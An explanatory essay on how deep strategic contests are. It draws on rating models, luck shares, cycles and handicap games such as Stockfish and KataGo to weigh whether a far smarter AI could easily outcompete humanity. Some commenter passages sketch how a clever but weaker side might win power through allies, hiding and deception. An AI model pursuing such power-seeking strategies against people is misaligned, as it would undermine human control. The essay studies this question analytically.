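# Is real-world strategic competition a deep or a shallow game?

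## What makes a contest deep or shallow?

A strategic contest is deep if many distinguishable levels of skill lie between its worst players and the best possible play. It is shallow if luck, or a low limit on how well anyone can play, soon makes further skill useless. Chess is deep, and a much stronger player can start a piece down and still win. People disagree about whether business, politics and war work the same way, especially in the debate over risks from AI. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, compared humanity facing a far more intelligent machine to an amateur facing a grandmaster. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can beat even a top chess engine if the engine starts without its queen, and that humans might have an advantage of that size. Who is right depends on how much skill affects the outcome of the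 particular contest. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from the study of games, so they are the easiest place to start.

### Levels and skill chains

Most rating systems for two-player games give each player one number and predict results from the difference between the numbers. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, a player rated d units above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Jerdee and Newman, in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, call one unit a "level". A player who is one level better wins about 73% of single contests. On chess's Elo scale, a level is about 174 points.

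Each additional level between two players multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. A two-level gap gives odds of e², about 7 to 1. A five-level gap gives e⁵, about 148 to 1, so the weaker player can expect to win roughly once in 150 games. titotal puts the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, at 2853 Elo points and the engine Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549, a gap of four levels, or odds of about 55 to 1.

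A skill chain is a sequence of players in which each beats the one before by one level, and its length measures the depth of the contest. The backgammon champion William Robertie describes much the same measure in *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (Gammon Press, 2014). He starts with the best player in the world, finds someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". Roulette gets zero, and chess gets about 14, since chess ratings run from roughly zero to 2800 and a 75% step takes about 200 points. Robertie guesses 8 each for backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em poker, 10 for Scrabble, and 40 for Go.

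Published depths are directly comparable only if they use the same step. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) requires only that each player beat the next 60% of the time. A 60% step is 0.4 of a level and a 75% step is 1.1 levels, so the same game looks 2.7 times as deep when measured in 60% steps. The paper also cites a count of Go players from a European ratings database, which found 13 classes at 75%. Robertie's figure of 40, which also uses 75% steps, therefore looks about three times too high, though he says he has little experience of Go.

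The figure of 148 to 1 also assumes that gaps in skill add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that they need not. In their simplest example, the first of three players narrowly beats both of the others, while the second crushes the third. The ranking is consistent, yet Elo can put the second player on top because it gives so much credit for a crushing win over a weak opponent. Some contests have no consistent ranking at all, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), researchers have found such cycles among Go programs and even in records of human chess. A long chain is therefore decent evidence that the player at the top beats the player at the bottom, but the exact odds between distant players are an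 extrapolation.

The length of a chain also depends on who is in it. Jerdee and Newman point out that a world-class chess tournament spans few levels, though chess as a whole spans many. They add that the distance from best to worst tends to grow with the sample size, so they measure the distance between an average pair of players instead.

A game can be deep by the chain definition without involving any skill. Cauwet and colleagues note that "Who was born first?" is extremely deep by this definition, because the older person always wins. This is a practical problem outside games. If each company in a long chain reliably outsells the next, the reason could be that it has more money, not more skill. The chain measures skill only if the competitors start out equal or if there is a way to correct for their initial advantages.

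### What luck does to the chain

*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses two invented games to show how easily the measure of depth can change when the skill involved does not.

In deca-chess, two people play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more games wins the match. If no game ends in a draw and a coin settles a 5–5 tie, a player who wins 60% of single games wins 73% of matches. A gap of 0.4 levels in chess therefore becomes a full level in deca-chess, and a ten-level chain becomes one of about 25, even though nobody has learned anything new about chess.

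Coin-chess works the other way. The players toss a three-sided coin. Two of the sides hand the win to one player or the other, and only the third leads to a game of chess. Here the luck share, the fraction of contests that go as if a coin had decided them whatever the players' skill, is two thirds. In general, if the luck share is a and the better player wins the skill part with probability q, that player wins overall with probability

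a/2 + (1 − a)q.

Jerdee and Newman use the same formula to include luck in their model. When the luck share a is 0.5, a player must win 96% of the contests decided by skill to win 73% overall, which takes about 3.2 levels of real skill. A ten-level chain therefore shrinks to about three levels. The table gives the same calculation for other luck shares.

| Luck share | Best possible chance of winning one contest | Levels of real skill behind one 73% step | What remains of a ten-level chain |
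|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 95% | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.53 | 73.5% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.54 | 73.0% | out of reach | 0 |

Moderate luck removes fewer levels than one might expect, but above a luck share of about 0.54 no levels remain, because even a perfect player has less than a 73% chance of winning a single contest. This cutoff depends on the choice of 73% as the threshold for a level. With a threshold of 60%, the cutoff would be 0.8, and the three-sided version of coin-chess, which has no levels in the table, would keep a bit under a third of the levels of chess.

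Luck reduces lopsided odds much more than close ones. With a luck share of only 2%, the weakest player still wins at least one contest in a hundred, so the odds can never exceed 99 to 1, and the 148 to 1 of a five-level gap is impossible. A vastly superior player would win a single contest "essentially always" only if the luck share were very close to zero.

Contests usually have more than one round, and extra rounds favor the better player. With a luck share of one half, a perfect player wins 75% of single rounds against a hopeless opponent but 95% of best-of-nine matches. Poker players rely on this effect. In *Beyond Chance?* (2015), Van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder ranked online players by their results over six months, drew hands at random from the records of the next six, and checked how often the earlier winners finished ahead of the earlier losers. It took about 1,500 hands for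 a player from the top 1% to finish ahead of one from the bottom 1% 75% of the time.

So a measure of depth means little until we define what counts as one contest. Robertie equalised time, comparing a 25-point backgammon match with a tournament chess game because both last four or five hours. The right unit is less obvious for an army or for a company, where it could be a product launch or the firm's whole life. A general who wins 55% of battles may have only a slight edge in the war or be nearly sure to win it, depending on how many battles the war contains and whether the army survives the first few.

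The share of luck in a game depends on how it is measured. In *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) took millions of recorded chess results and had to replace three in four with coin flips before the ratings bunched together as tightly as those of poker players. They class poker as mainly a game of chance. In *Quantifying Skill and Chance*, Silver (2025) uses a game's tree of decisions and chance events to score it on an index from −1 for a coin toss to +1 for chess. Poker scores 0.33, on the side of skill. Both results can be right, because the method of Duersch and colleagues measures how far apart today's players are, while Silver's measures how much control the game gives to choices as against chance.

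### Depth as a return on effort

Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues (2017), in *Depth in Strategic Games*, offer an alternative to starting from win rates. They treat a game as a problem to solve, and its depth as its capacity to keep rewarding more problem-solving effort. They picture a curve that plots strength of play, up to perfect play, against the resources a strategy uses: computing steps, working memory and the length of the strategy's own description. A deep game has a long "strategy ladder", a series of approximate solutions in which each is better than the last and takes more resources to find or run. In a shallow game, the best available strategy is simple, such as brute-force search or a single trick that leaves nothing more to learn.

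The skill ceiling is the point where the curve goes flat and better play no longer improves results. Most people reach it in tic-tac-toe as children. The slope below the ceiling also matters. If each further improvement takes a thousand times as much computation as the one before, players will make few of them, and the contest will be shallow for practical purposes even if perfect play is far off.

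The LessWrong post proposes a related fix for its own two games. Each person plays some matches half-heartedly and others with full effort, in matches long enough to rule out luck, and the gap between the two performances is the unit of skill. Chess, deca-chess and coin-chess then come out equally deep, as they should. A commenter objected that "whoever is taller wins" would still be the deepest game in the world, with a depth of seven billion, and the post's author agreed. The curve that Lantz and colleagues draw handles this case better, because it is flat from the start when thinking harder doesn't help a player win.

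Lantz and colleagues want depth to be an objective property of the game, but Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, doubt that it can be. One player is good at long plans, another at probabilities and a third at bluffing, and each will find different games deep. The same goes for computer programs built on different methods. This seems right as far as it goes, which makes it hard to learn about very strong players by watching ordinary ones. A curve plotted from human play ends at the skill of the strongest humans. Its shape beyond that point is a guess unless a stronger player turns up, as happened in chess.

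### Spread, headroom and power

People who argue about depth in the real world tend to conflate three quantities that can vary independently: the spread of skill among current competitors, the headroom above them, and how much a given edge changes who ends up with power. Headroom is the part of the skill chain above the best current human players.

Checkers has a wide spread of human skill but little headroom above the best players. About eight of Robertie's steps separate a beginner from a champion. But computer scientists have proved that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so a master who makes almost no mistakes will rarely lose to any machine.

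A game called Guess the Digit of Pi is an example of the reverse. *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018) takes it from the textbook *Characteristics of Games*. One player picks an eight-digit number, and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of π in that position. Almost everyone has to guess, so the spread among human players is close to zero, and a statistician who saw only the results would conclude that the game was pure chance. A computer with the digits stored would never lose, so the game has enormous headroom, which no amount of data on human players would reveal.

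That example should worry both sides of the dispute. If chief executives or generals turned out to differ very little in skill once luck is accounted for, they might all be close to the ceiling, as adults are in tic-tac-toe, or they might equally be guessing digits. A narrow spread is consistent with both explanations, so only some other kind of evidence can tell them apart.

Chess has a wide spread and at least four levels of headroom, but neither has much effect on who holds power. People have been unable to beat Stockfish for years, and this has given it no power outside chess. In a betting game, by contrast, a small edge can decide who ends up with everything. Suppose two players start with 100 chips each and bet one chip a round until one of them has all the chips, and the better player wins 51% of rounds. That edge is one twenty-fifth of a level per round, too small to notice in an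 evening's play. Yet by the standard formula for this problem, known as the gambler's ruin, the better player ends up with every chip about 98% of the time. Even starting with 10 chips against 190, the better player wins them all about one time in three, compared with one time in twenty for an evenly matched player. The edge has this effect only because there are many small bets. If the two players with 100 chips each bet everything on the first round, the better player wins just 51% of the time.

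## How deep are the contests that have been measured?

Measuring depth requires a long record of who beat whom, and such records exist mainly for sports, games and animal groups. In the broadest study, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Jerdee and Newman fitted one model to 15 records, from Scrabble tournaments to dominance contests among hyenas, and found that human social hierarchies were deeper than chess. This seems to favor the view that real-world competition is deep, but the result depends heavily on who competed and what counted as a win.

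### Fitting luck and depth to a record of wins

The model gives each competitor a score s. Competitor i beats competitor j with probability

a/2 + (1 − a) / (1 + e^(−b(s_i − s_j))).

This is the coin-chess formula with the skill part written out. The luck share is a, and the new parameter b is the depth. The scores follow a bell curve, scaled so that two competitors picked at random are typically one unit apart. Multiplying the scores by b converts them from units into levels, so b is the number of levels between a typical pair.

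A larger value of the parameter b makes the curve steeper in the middle, so a modest gap in score is enough for a near-certain win. The stronger side's maximum chance of winning falls as the parameter a increases.

Any choice of scores, luck share and depth implies a probability for each result, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. Jerdee and Newman combine this with the prior assumptions that all luck shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely and that very large depths are less likely than small ones. A program then draws a few thousand combinations of values, favoring those that fit best, and averages them to produce the estimates. To check the model, they hid a fifth of each record, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden results. It did at least as well as the standard rating methods.

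The table gives the estimates, with luck shares and best-to-worst distances from the appendix to Jerdee and Newman's preprint. The last column shows the depth when they force the luck share to zero.

| Contest | Levels between a typical pair | Levels from best to worst | Luck share | Typical pair, assuming no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1.01 | 3.7 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
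| Chess (online) | 1.17 | 4.2 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| Tennis (men's professional) | 1.44 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 1.34 |
| Soccer (men's international) | 1.73 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 1.58 |
| Video game (Super Smash Bros. Melee) | 1.77 | 5.1 | 0.07 | 1.55 |
| High-school friendships | 3.54 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 12.1 | 0.01 | 3.88 |
| Hiring by business schools | 4.36 | 11.7 | 0.01 | 4.07 |
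| Vervet monkeys | 6.01 | 17.1 | 0.07 | 3.57 |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 24.8 | 0.11 | 3.76 |
| Baboons | 13.19 | 39.0 | 0.02 | 9.37 |
| Sparrows | 22.92 | 69.7 | 0.02 | 8.68 |
| Mice | 26.48 | 72.3 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 246.4 | 0.02 | 9.83 |

With these values, the better of two typical Scrabble players wins about 65% of games, and the better of two typical business schools "wins" about 98% of the time.

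Upsets still happen in the deep hierarchies. The lowest-ranked mouse beats the top mouse about one time in eight. Jerdee and Newman suggest that without such chances the weaker animals would have no reason to compete. For sports, they cannot rule out that luck plays no part. When few matches are lopsided, a shallow contest without luck produces almost the same results as a deeper one with a lot of luck.

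The exact values of the largest depth estimates deserve little trust. If 29 hyenas span 246 levels, neighbors in the ranking are almost nine levels apart on average, so before accounting for luck, the odds would favor the higher-ranked hyena by several thousand to one. The 1,913 recorded interactions are too few to establish such odds. Jerdee and Newman find that for hyenas their model predicts about as well as a method that assumes infinite depth and looks for the ranking with the fewest upsets. Forcing the luck share from 0.02 to zero cuts the depth estimate to a tenth of its value. The data show that hyenas have a strict pecking order, but whether a typical pair is ten levels apart or a hundred depends on the assumptions.

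The broad pattern is more robust, because even without luck in the model, every sport and game stays below 1.6 levels and every social hierarchy stays above 2. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, found a similar division without assuming any formula for how skill turns into wins. They estimated the shape of that relationship from 11 data sets, once with polynomials and once with a neural network, and the two methods agreed. The five human games resembled one another, as did the four animal hierarchies. The two academic hiring records resembled the animal hierarchies more than the games.

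### Who gets to compete

Chess ratings span about 16 levels in all, but the chess players in the table span only about four. They were a random sample of people who had played at least 200 games on one website, so the sample left out most beginners and must have included few world-class players.

Jerdee and Newman think that all the sports look shallow because leagues bring together equals, whose matches are more fun to play and watch. In the University of Michigan's *'Shallow' sports and 'deep' social hierarchies* (2024), Newman says that basketball is not really a shallow sport, since people play it at many levels, but nobody sees a point in matching ordinary high-school students against NBA professionals. Jerdee adds that the NBA narrows the range further by giving its worst teams better odds of drafting good young players.

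*Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) shows how much a few competitors can matter. For 1,503 seasons from 198 leagues in four sports, it compares the spread of final points with the spread that equally good teams would produce by chance. It then removes the team furthest from the average, recalculates, and repeats this until the rest of the league looks random. In Spain's top soccer league this took about three removals out of 20 teams, and Real Madrid was among those removed in all ten seasons. The NBA needed 17 to 25 removals out of 30. The procedure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because removing the most extreme team shrinks the spread even when luck alone made it extreme. Still, without its two or three best clubs, Spanish soccer would show little sign that skill matters.

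Business and war probably filter their competitors too. A company seldom enters a market where it has no hope of succeeding, and a government that expects a crushing defeat may concede before the fighting starts. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1977 model by the organization theorist James March, in which competition removes the less able until everyone left is highly skilled and the most successful are mainly the luckiest. Competition among the survivors would then look shallow in the records, even if running a company were as deep as chess.

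Some of Jerdee and Newman's choices instead make contests look deeper than they are, because they throw out the most even results. Their model doesn't allow draws, so they deleted drawn matches, which removed 10–30% of the matches in chess and soccer. They also deleted friendships in which each student named the other.

### Status and headroom

The human hierarchies in the table are not strategic contests, because the two sides are not trying to outthink each other. A department wins when another department hires one of its doctoral graduates, and a student wins when a classmate names them as a friend without being named back. A large, famous department can keep winning for decades because its name attracts good students and impresses hiring committees. The depth of 4.25 therefore measures how steep the prestige hierarchy is, not strategic skill.

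The figure of 12 levels from best to worst is partly extrapolation, even as a measure of prestige. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) uses a model that lets competitors share a rank when the data cannot separate them. The model sorts computer science departments into only five ranks, with a few elite universities dominating the rest.

None of these estimates measures how far a competitor could surpass the best current players. If Stockfish joined the 917 chess players in the data, the skill gap between a typical pair would hardly change, although the engine is far stronger than any human. The measured depth of a game or sport is therefore weak evidence about whether a much smarter competitor could win easily.

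### Cycles and the spinning top

Every depth in the table also relies on the assumption that one number can describe each competitor. If three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, the result of each match is certain. Yet once each pair has played the same number of matches, all three have the same record. The model therefore gives them equal scores and a 50% chance of winning every match, which makes a perfectly predictable contest look like pure luck. Counting a skill chain makes the same game look infinitely deep, because the chain can go around the cycle forever.

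The mix of players also distorts ratings in such games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that near-copies of one competitor can shift everyone's Elo rating. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses scissors will get a high rating if most opponents choose paper.

A skill chain can survive some cycles if they occur mostly between players of similar strength. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that many games have this structure. The top's height represents strength, and its width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. It is narrow at the bottom, where all play is terrible, and wide in the middle, where many styles have different weaknesses. It narrows again toward the top because near-perfect play has few weaknesses to exploit.

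"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In a long game, early moves can carry information without settling the result, so a programmer could write strategies that recognize each other from the opening and then win or lose in any prearranged pattern, including a cycle. Strong players cannot waste moves like this, which is why the cycles shrink at high levels of skill.

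To find the spinning-top shape in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers. They first find a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average. The strategies in that mix form the top layer. The researchers then remove that layer, find the equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and repeat until none are left. The number of layers measures depth, and the size of each layer indicates how much cycling happens there. They found the shape in board games such as Hex and Go and in the war game StarCraft II.

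Those strategies came from computer programs, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in a database of more than a billion online games between people (*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, 2021). Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and became rarer at higher ratings. They suggest that cycles are one reason players get stuck in the 1300 to 1700 range, since a change of style that helps against some opponents hurts against others.

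A single rating can still clearly fail to predict results between programs. *CHSM8* (2026) describes three chess programs rated on their games against a weakened Stockfish, one at 1890 and the other two at 2001 and 2021. By the Elo formula, the lowest-rated program should have scored about a third of the points against each of the others, but it won both matches, with 57.5% and 56.1%.

But a cycle in a list of results may just reflect an upset. If three equally good players each play each other once, they produce a cycle a quarter of the time. To allow for this, Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*, simulated real tennis and fencing seasons, drawing winners at random according to the players' ratings. In both men's tennis and men's sabre, the real seasons contained fewer cycles than the simulations, so rock-paper-scissors relationships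 seem to add little there. The format also affected the count. Knockout tournaments showed weaker hierarchies and more cycles than groups in which everyone fences everyone.

If a contest has the spinning-top shape, cycles can help a weak player whose style troubles opponents of roughly the same strength, but that style won't help against a much stronger player.

### Would war and business have cycles?

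Two games that Czarnecki and colleagues tested lacked the shape. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The other was Blotto, where two commanders with equal armies secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields and the larger force takes each field. In Blotto the cycles grow toward the top. A commander who picks among plans at random, in the right proportions, will break even on average against any opponent, just as someone who rolls a die to choose rock, paper or scissors will.

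Parts of war and business resemble Blotto. An army may have to spread its troops along a front before it knows where the enemy will attack, and a company may have to divide its research budget among products before it knows what a competitor is developing. In such decisions, being smarter helps little against a rival who randomizes well. But a commander who learns the other side's plan in time will win easily, so skill at spying, deception and quick redeployment still matters. StarCraft II also has hidden information, and its units counter one another, yet it still looks like a spinning top.

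Cycles therefore seem likely among particular plans, weapons and business models, and less likely among whole organizations that can switch between them. This is an argument from analogy, because studies of cycles have mostly covered games, sports and animals. Even for animals, the evidence is tentative. Jerdee and Newman found that a model that allows cycles predicted better than their own model for dogs, baboons, sparrows and hyenas, but worse for most of the other records.

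Work from 2025 and 2026 has not extended depth estimates to markets or wars either. It has stayed close to sport and academic hiring. *Empirical Analysis of Hierarchy and Shared Macroscopic Organization in Soccer Leagues*, for example, uses a Bradley-Terry analysis. One obstacle is that the model needs many separate contests between pairs. According to the University of Michigan release, it cannot handle elections, where all the candidates compete at once. Most markets have the same problem. Wars more often have two sides, but the same two countries rarely fight often enough to provide a useful record.

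Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis come closest to measuring conflict in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*. They studied how unevenly victories were spread among German fighter aces in the Second World War, alongside research grants and Olympic medals. They ask when such uneven totals reflect runaway dominance and when they reflect a fair chance for skill to accumulate. Victory totals alone are not enough to calculate a depth in levels, because they leave out whom each pilot fought and how many chances he had to win.

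## Why might business, politics and war be deep?

People who think business, politics and war are deep argue from the structure of these contests, because markets and wars have no usable record of repeated matches. They point to the number of possible moves, the freedom to invent new ones, the length of the contest, pressure from rivals, and how badly people seem to play. Most of these arguments appear in the LessWrong discussion under titotal's chess experiment.

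### More possible moves

One commenter there argued that intelligence helps for longer in games with more possible positions. Tic-tac-toe has so few that anyone can draw against any machine. Chess has far more, though some people think the best engines could already draw against a perfect player. The physical world has vastly more states and actions than chess, so the commenter expects intelligence to keep helping far above the human level, and compares people to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules.

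The argument that real-world competition is deep because it offers so many options assumes that more options mean more depth. A very small game must be shallow, but a large one can be shallow too. If tic-tac-toe let players choose among a million colors of ink, there would be vastly more possible games, but a child could still force a draw. Comparing Go with chess is a fairer test. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and chess has something like 10^45. The count of European Go players found 13 skill classes, each beating the one below it 75% of the time, and Robertie's figure for chess is about 14. Go's extra positions have not produced visibly more classes among human players, though Go may have more room for skill beyond the best humans, where both counts stop.

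Another commenter thought that most real decisions are more forgiving than chess moves, because many actions similar to the best one usually work nearly as well. A shop that charges $20.10 when the ideal price is $20.00 loses almost nothing, while a chess player who puts a rook one square away from the right one can lose the game. The commenter added that in an uncertain world only plans with a wide margin for error are practical, which rules out many of the cleverest. More precise control would make more plans usable, but control takes resources as well as intelligence.

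The number of possible moves matters less for depth than how rare the good ones are and whether thinking can find them. Codebreaking is demanding in this sense because a nearly correct key is useless, but setting prices mostly isn't. Business, politics and war contain both kinds of problem, and we can't infer the proportions from the size of the world.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story on LessWrong, ridicules the idea that there is little skill to gain beyond one's own level. Its hero, Mr. Humman, believes that chess players reach a "top tier" once they know the core insights, and that nobody in that tier is really better than anyone else. A visiting master then beats him easily. But the master tells Humman that one player can be "just better" at chess because it is a smaller universe than the Earth, and that outside chess, Humman surely knows many things the master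 doesn't. On that view, a larger world leaves more room for a weaker player to know something useful that a stronger one doesn't, such as which local roads flood in spring.

### Leaving the old game

Even titotal grants that the real world has features chess lacks that favor the more intelligent side, such as secret information, new technology and betrayal. A commenter added that a clever side with few resources would avoid open battle and instead make allies, hide, deceive and quietly gather strength until it had closed the gap, a strategy with no legal equivalent in chess.

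One argument for depth is that players in business, politics and war can change the game. Even if every fixed game has a skill ceiling, they can get past it by inventing a technology, founding an institution, recruiting allies or changing the rules. Choosing well among such moves takes skill, so more skill should keep helping after players have mastered the old game. The usual military examples are new weapons and conquests by small forces.

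The AI industry offers a business example. Fortune (2026) describes the American approach as capital-intensive, with massive data centers, soaring pay for researchers and billion-dollar investments in frontier science. Chinese companies, which face different conditions, have instead put much of their effort into cheap models that anyone can download and modify. One of these, Alibaba's Qwen, was not the most capable model available, but Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that Airbnb relied heavily on it because it was good, fast and cheap.

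This shows that leaving the old game can work, but it is weaker evidence that doing so takes exceptional skill, because a company that can't outspend its rivals has an obvious reason to compete on price. The rivals can also change the rules, for example by persuading their government to restrict the newcomer's products.

The commenter with the four-year-old had argued from an earlier stage of this rivalry that skill matters more than money, since the Chinese government was far richer than OpenAI but could not match its language models. Another commenter replied that China had not spent all its money on language models. The relevant comparison is between what each side budgeted for them, and Fortune describes the American leaders as the well-funded ones.

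An attack that looks decisive under the existing rules may fail once the defender changes them, as a dispute over Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to forge British banknotes, suggests. One commenter thought that human institutions were badly designed and fairly easy to bring down, and that the forgers had come close to wrecking the British economy but were unwilling to go through with it. Another asked for a source for the claim about the forgers. A third pointed out that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes, then issued a more secure note.

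Open-ended options raise the limit on how well both sides can play. They favor the better strategist only when inventing a new way to compete is easier than blocking it, and established companies and governments often have more power to block it.

### Time to recover

The writer Gwern Branwen, known for early arguments that larger AI models would keep improving, predicted in a comment on titotal's post that a head start would help a weaker player less in Go than in chess. Go has a larger board and longer games, so the better player has more chances to punish errors and catch up, "slightly superior move by slightly superior move". Gwern added that the real world is more like Go than chess in this respect.

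A simple calculation shows why the length of a contest matters. Suppose two sides compete over a series of decisions. The better side has a 55% chance of winning each one, and whoever wins the majority wins the contest. In the last column of the table, the weaker side starts ten decisions ahead.

| Independent decisions | Better side wins from an even start | Better side wins when ten behind |
|---|---|---|
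| 1 | 55% | 0% |
| 11 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 101 | 84% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Over 101 decisions, the head start cancels the whole advantage in skill. Over 1,001 it hardly matters.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but real ones often aren't. A recession can make a company's new factory, advertising campaign and foreign expansion all fail. Suppose the 101 decisions fall into 11 groups of about nine, and everything in a group succeeds or fails together. The better side then has in effect only about 11 independent decisions, and wins about 63% of the time instead of 84%. By the standard formula for correlated samples, an average correlation of only about 0.08 between decisions is enough to reduce 101 to the equivalent of 11 independent ones. Even if a country makes thousands of decisions in a war, a few common causes can determine the outcome.

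The table also leaves out compounding advantage, where a lead brings resources that make it easier to extend the lead. Compounding can help a skilled newcomer. A company one tenth the size of its rival that grows 20% a year, while the rival grows 7%, will catch up in about 20 years. But compounding helps whoever is ahead, whether the lead came from skill, luck or inheritance. If the larger company can use its size to grow just as fast, the smaller one never catches up.

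Handicap games are the closest thing to an experiment on recovering from a disadvantage. titotal, whose estimated rating was about 1100, played the engine Stockfish 14 with various pieces removed from its side. He won nine of ten games when it lacked a queen and about half when it lacked two bishops. When it lacked only a rook, he needed about 50 games to get his first win. Gwern and others objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because its developers had not prepared it for games that start a queen down, and because it chose moves as if its opponent would reply perfectly, so it set few traps.

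They were right that a better-suited program would do far better. Developers of another chess engine, Leela, have since built versions for playing with missing pieces. The commenter simplegeometry reports that the version that starts without a knight won 19 games, drew 3 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Alex Lenderman. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a person needed a blitz rating of about 2550 on the website Lichess, where titotal's was 1200, to break even with Leela when it started without its queen. An extra queen is evidently worth much less against an opponent that is good at exploiting human mistakes.

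Go had its own test in July 2026, when the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) put his lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning it at 99%, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Even so, most people in the Go world expected him to lose the match, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

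Shin's tactics fit Gwern's explanation well. According to the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), he began the second game with a long standard sequence that shrank the open part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the last game he avoided fights and protected his territory. titotal had done much the same in chess by trading pieces whenever he could. KataGo's main developer had described this pattern in the LessWrong thread. In some of KataGo's training games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other. The side with more search learns to seek positions where mistakes are likely, and the weaker side learns to prefer simple ones.

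The match doesn't settle whether a handicap is easier to overcome in Go than in chess. Shin is stronger relative to other human Go players than Lenderman is relative to other human chess players. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. A fair comparison would need players of matched strength in both games, with handicaps worth the same number of levels.

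Outside games, the side with more resources can sometimes end the contest early. titotal gives the example of a missile heading for your server farm, which is hard to stop by thinking better than your opponent. But companies and armies don't have to wait for their opponents to move, as a chess engine does. A side that thinks and acts much faster can therefore make more decisions in the same period, which in effect lengthens the contest.

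### Rivals who keep improving

Many products are already close to as good as they can get. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gives the example of forks. If today's forks are 95% as good as possible, even a perfect designer can add little. Grace thinks competition is different, because the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's. As long as the opponent keeps competing and regaining lost ground, the returns to further improvement don't necessarily diminish.

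Suppose one maker raises the quality of its forks from 95% to 96% of the ideal. Diners will barely notice, but if shops always stock the better fork, that maker takes the whole market. Competition can therefore make a tiny improvement very valuable, but only if there is still room to improve. Tic-tac-toe is as competitive as chess, yet two competent players will always draw. Shops also have to notice the improvement. If they can't tell the two forks apart, they will choose more or less by chance, and the better maker may gain nothing.

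Another limit Grace points out is that the prize in a purely competitive task doesn't grow. A better player can take more of it, but if everyone improves together, nobody ends up better off. She imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally superb AI defense lawyers, so that trials turn out much as they do now. She also imagines brilliant advertisements that soon meet much better resistance from the public.

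The outcome therefore depends on how long one side can stay ahead before the others copy its methods or find a defense. The fixed prize is a real objection to the idea that more intelligence will make everyone richer, but a weaker one in a struggle for power, where the aim is to take the existing prize.

### Mistakes in plain sight

The commenter with the four-year-old also argued that we see people navigate the world poorly every day. Companies launch products nobody wants, and governments start wars they later regret. If the best human players make many mistakes, much better play must be possible.

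The commenter admitted that these mistakes are usually visible only in hindsight, which is a serious weakness. A perfect decision-maker who takes 100 gambles, each with a 60% chance of success, will still fail about 40 times. Someone who looks only at the failures will find warning signs in most of them and forget that the successes had them too. A mistake is evidence of headroom only if a better reasoner could have avoided it with the information available at the time, and some events are too chaotic for anyone to foresee.

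Hindsight can also make a foreseeable loss look like bad luck. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman blames luck for his defeat because he "had had no way of foreseeing" the move that lost him his last rook. The master could see that Humman was hardly looking ahead. When experienced executives or generals agree that nobody could have predicted a disaster, they may be right, or they may all lack the skill to predict it, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

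One way around the problem is to look at how people think instead of how their decisions turned out. Grace notes that before calculators existed, people could have predicted that machines would far surpass us at arithmetic, because we can hold only a few digits in our heads and the task doesn't seem to require that limit. She suspects that people often use mental machinery meant for something else, and says she thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water. If economic policy depends on that kind of thinking, a mind built for the subject could plausibly do better. How much better depends on whether crude thinking limits the results or the economy is too unpredictable for better thinking to help much. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but doesn't consider it obvious.

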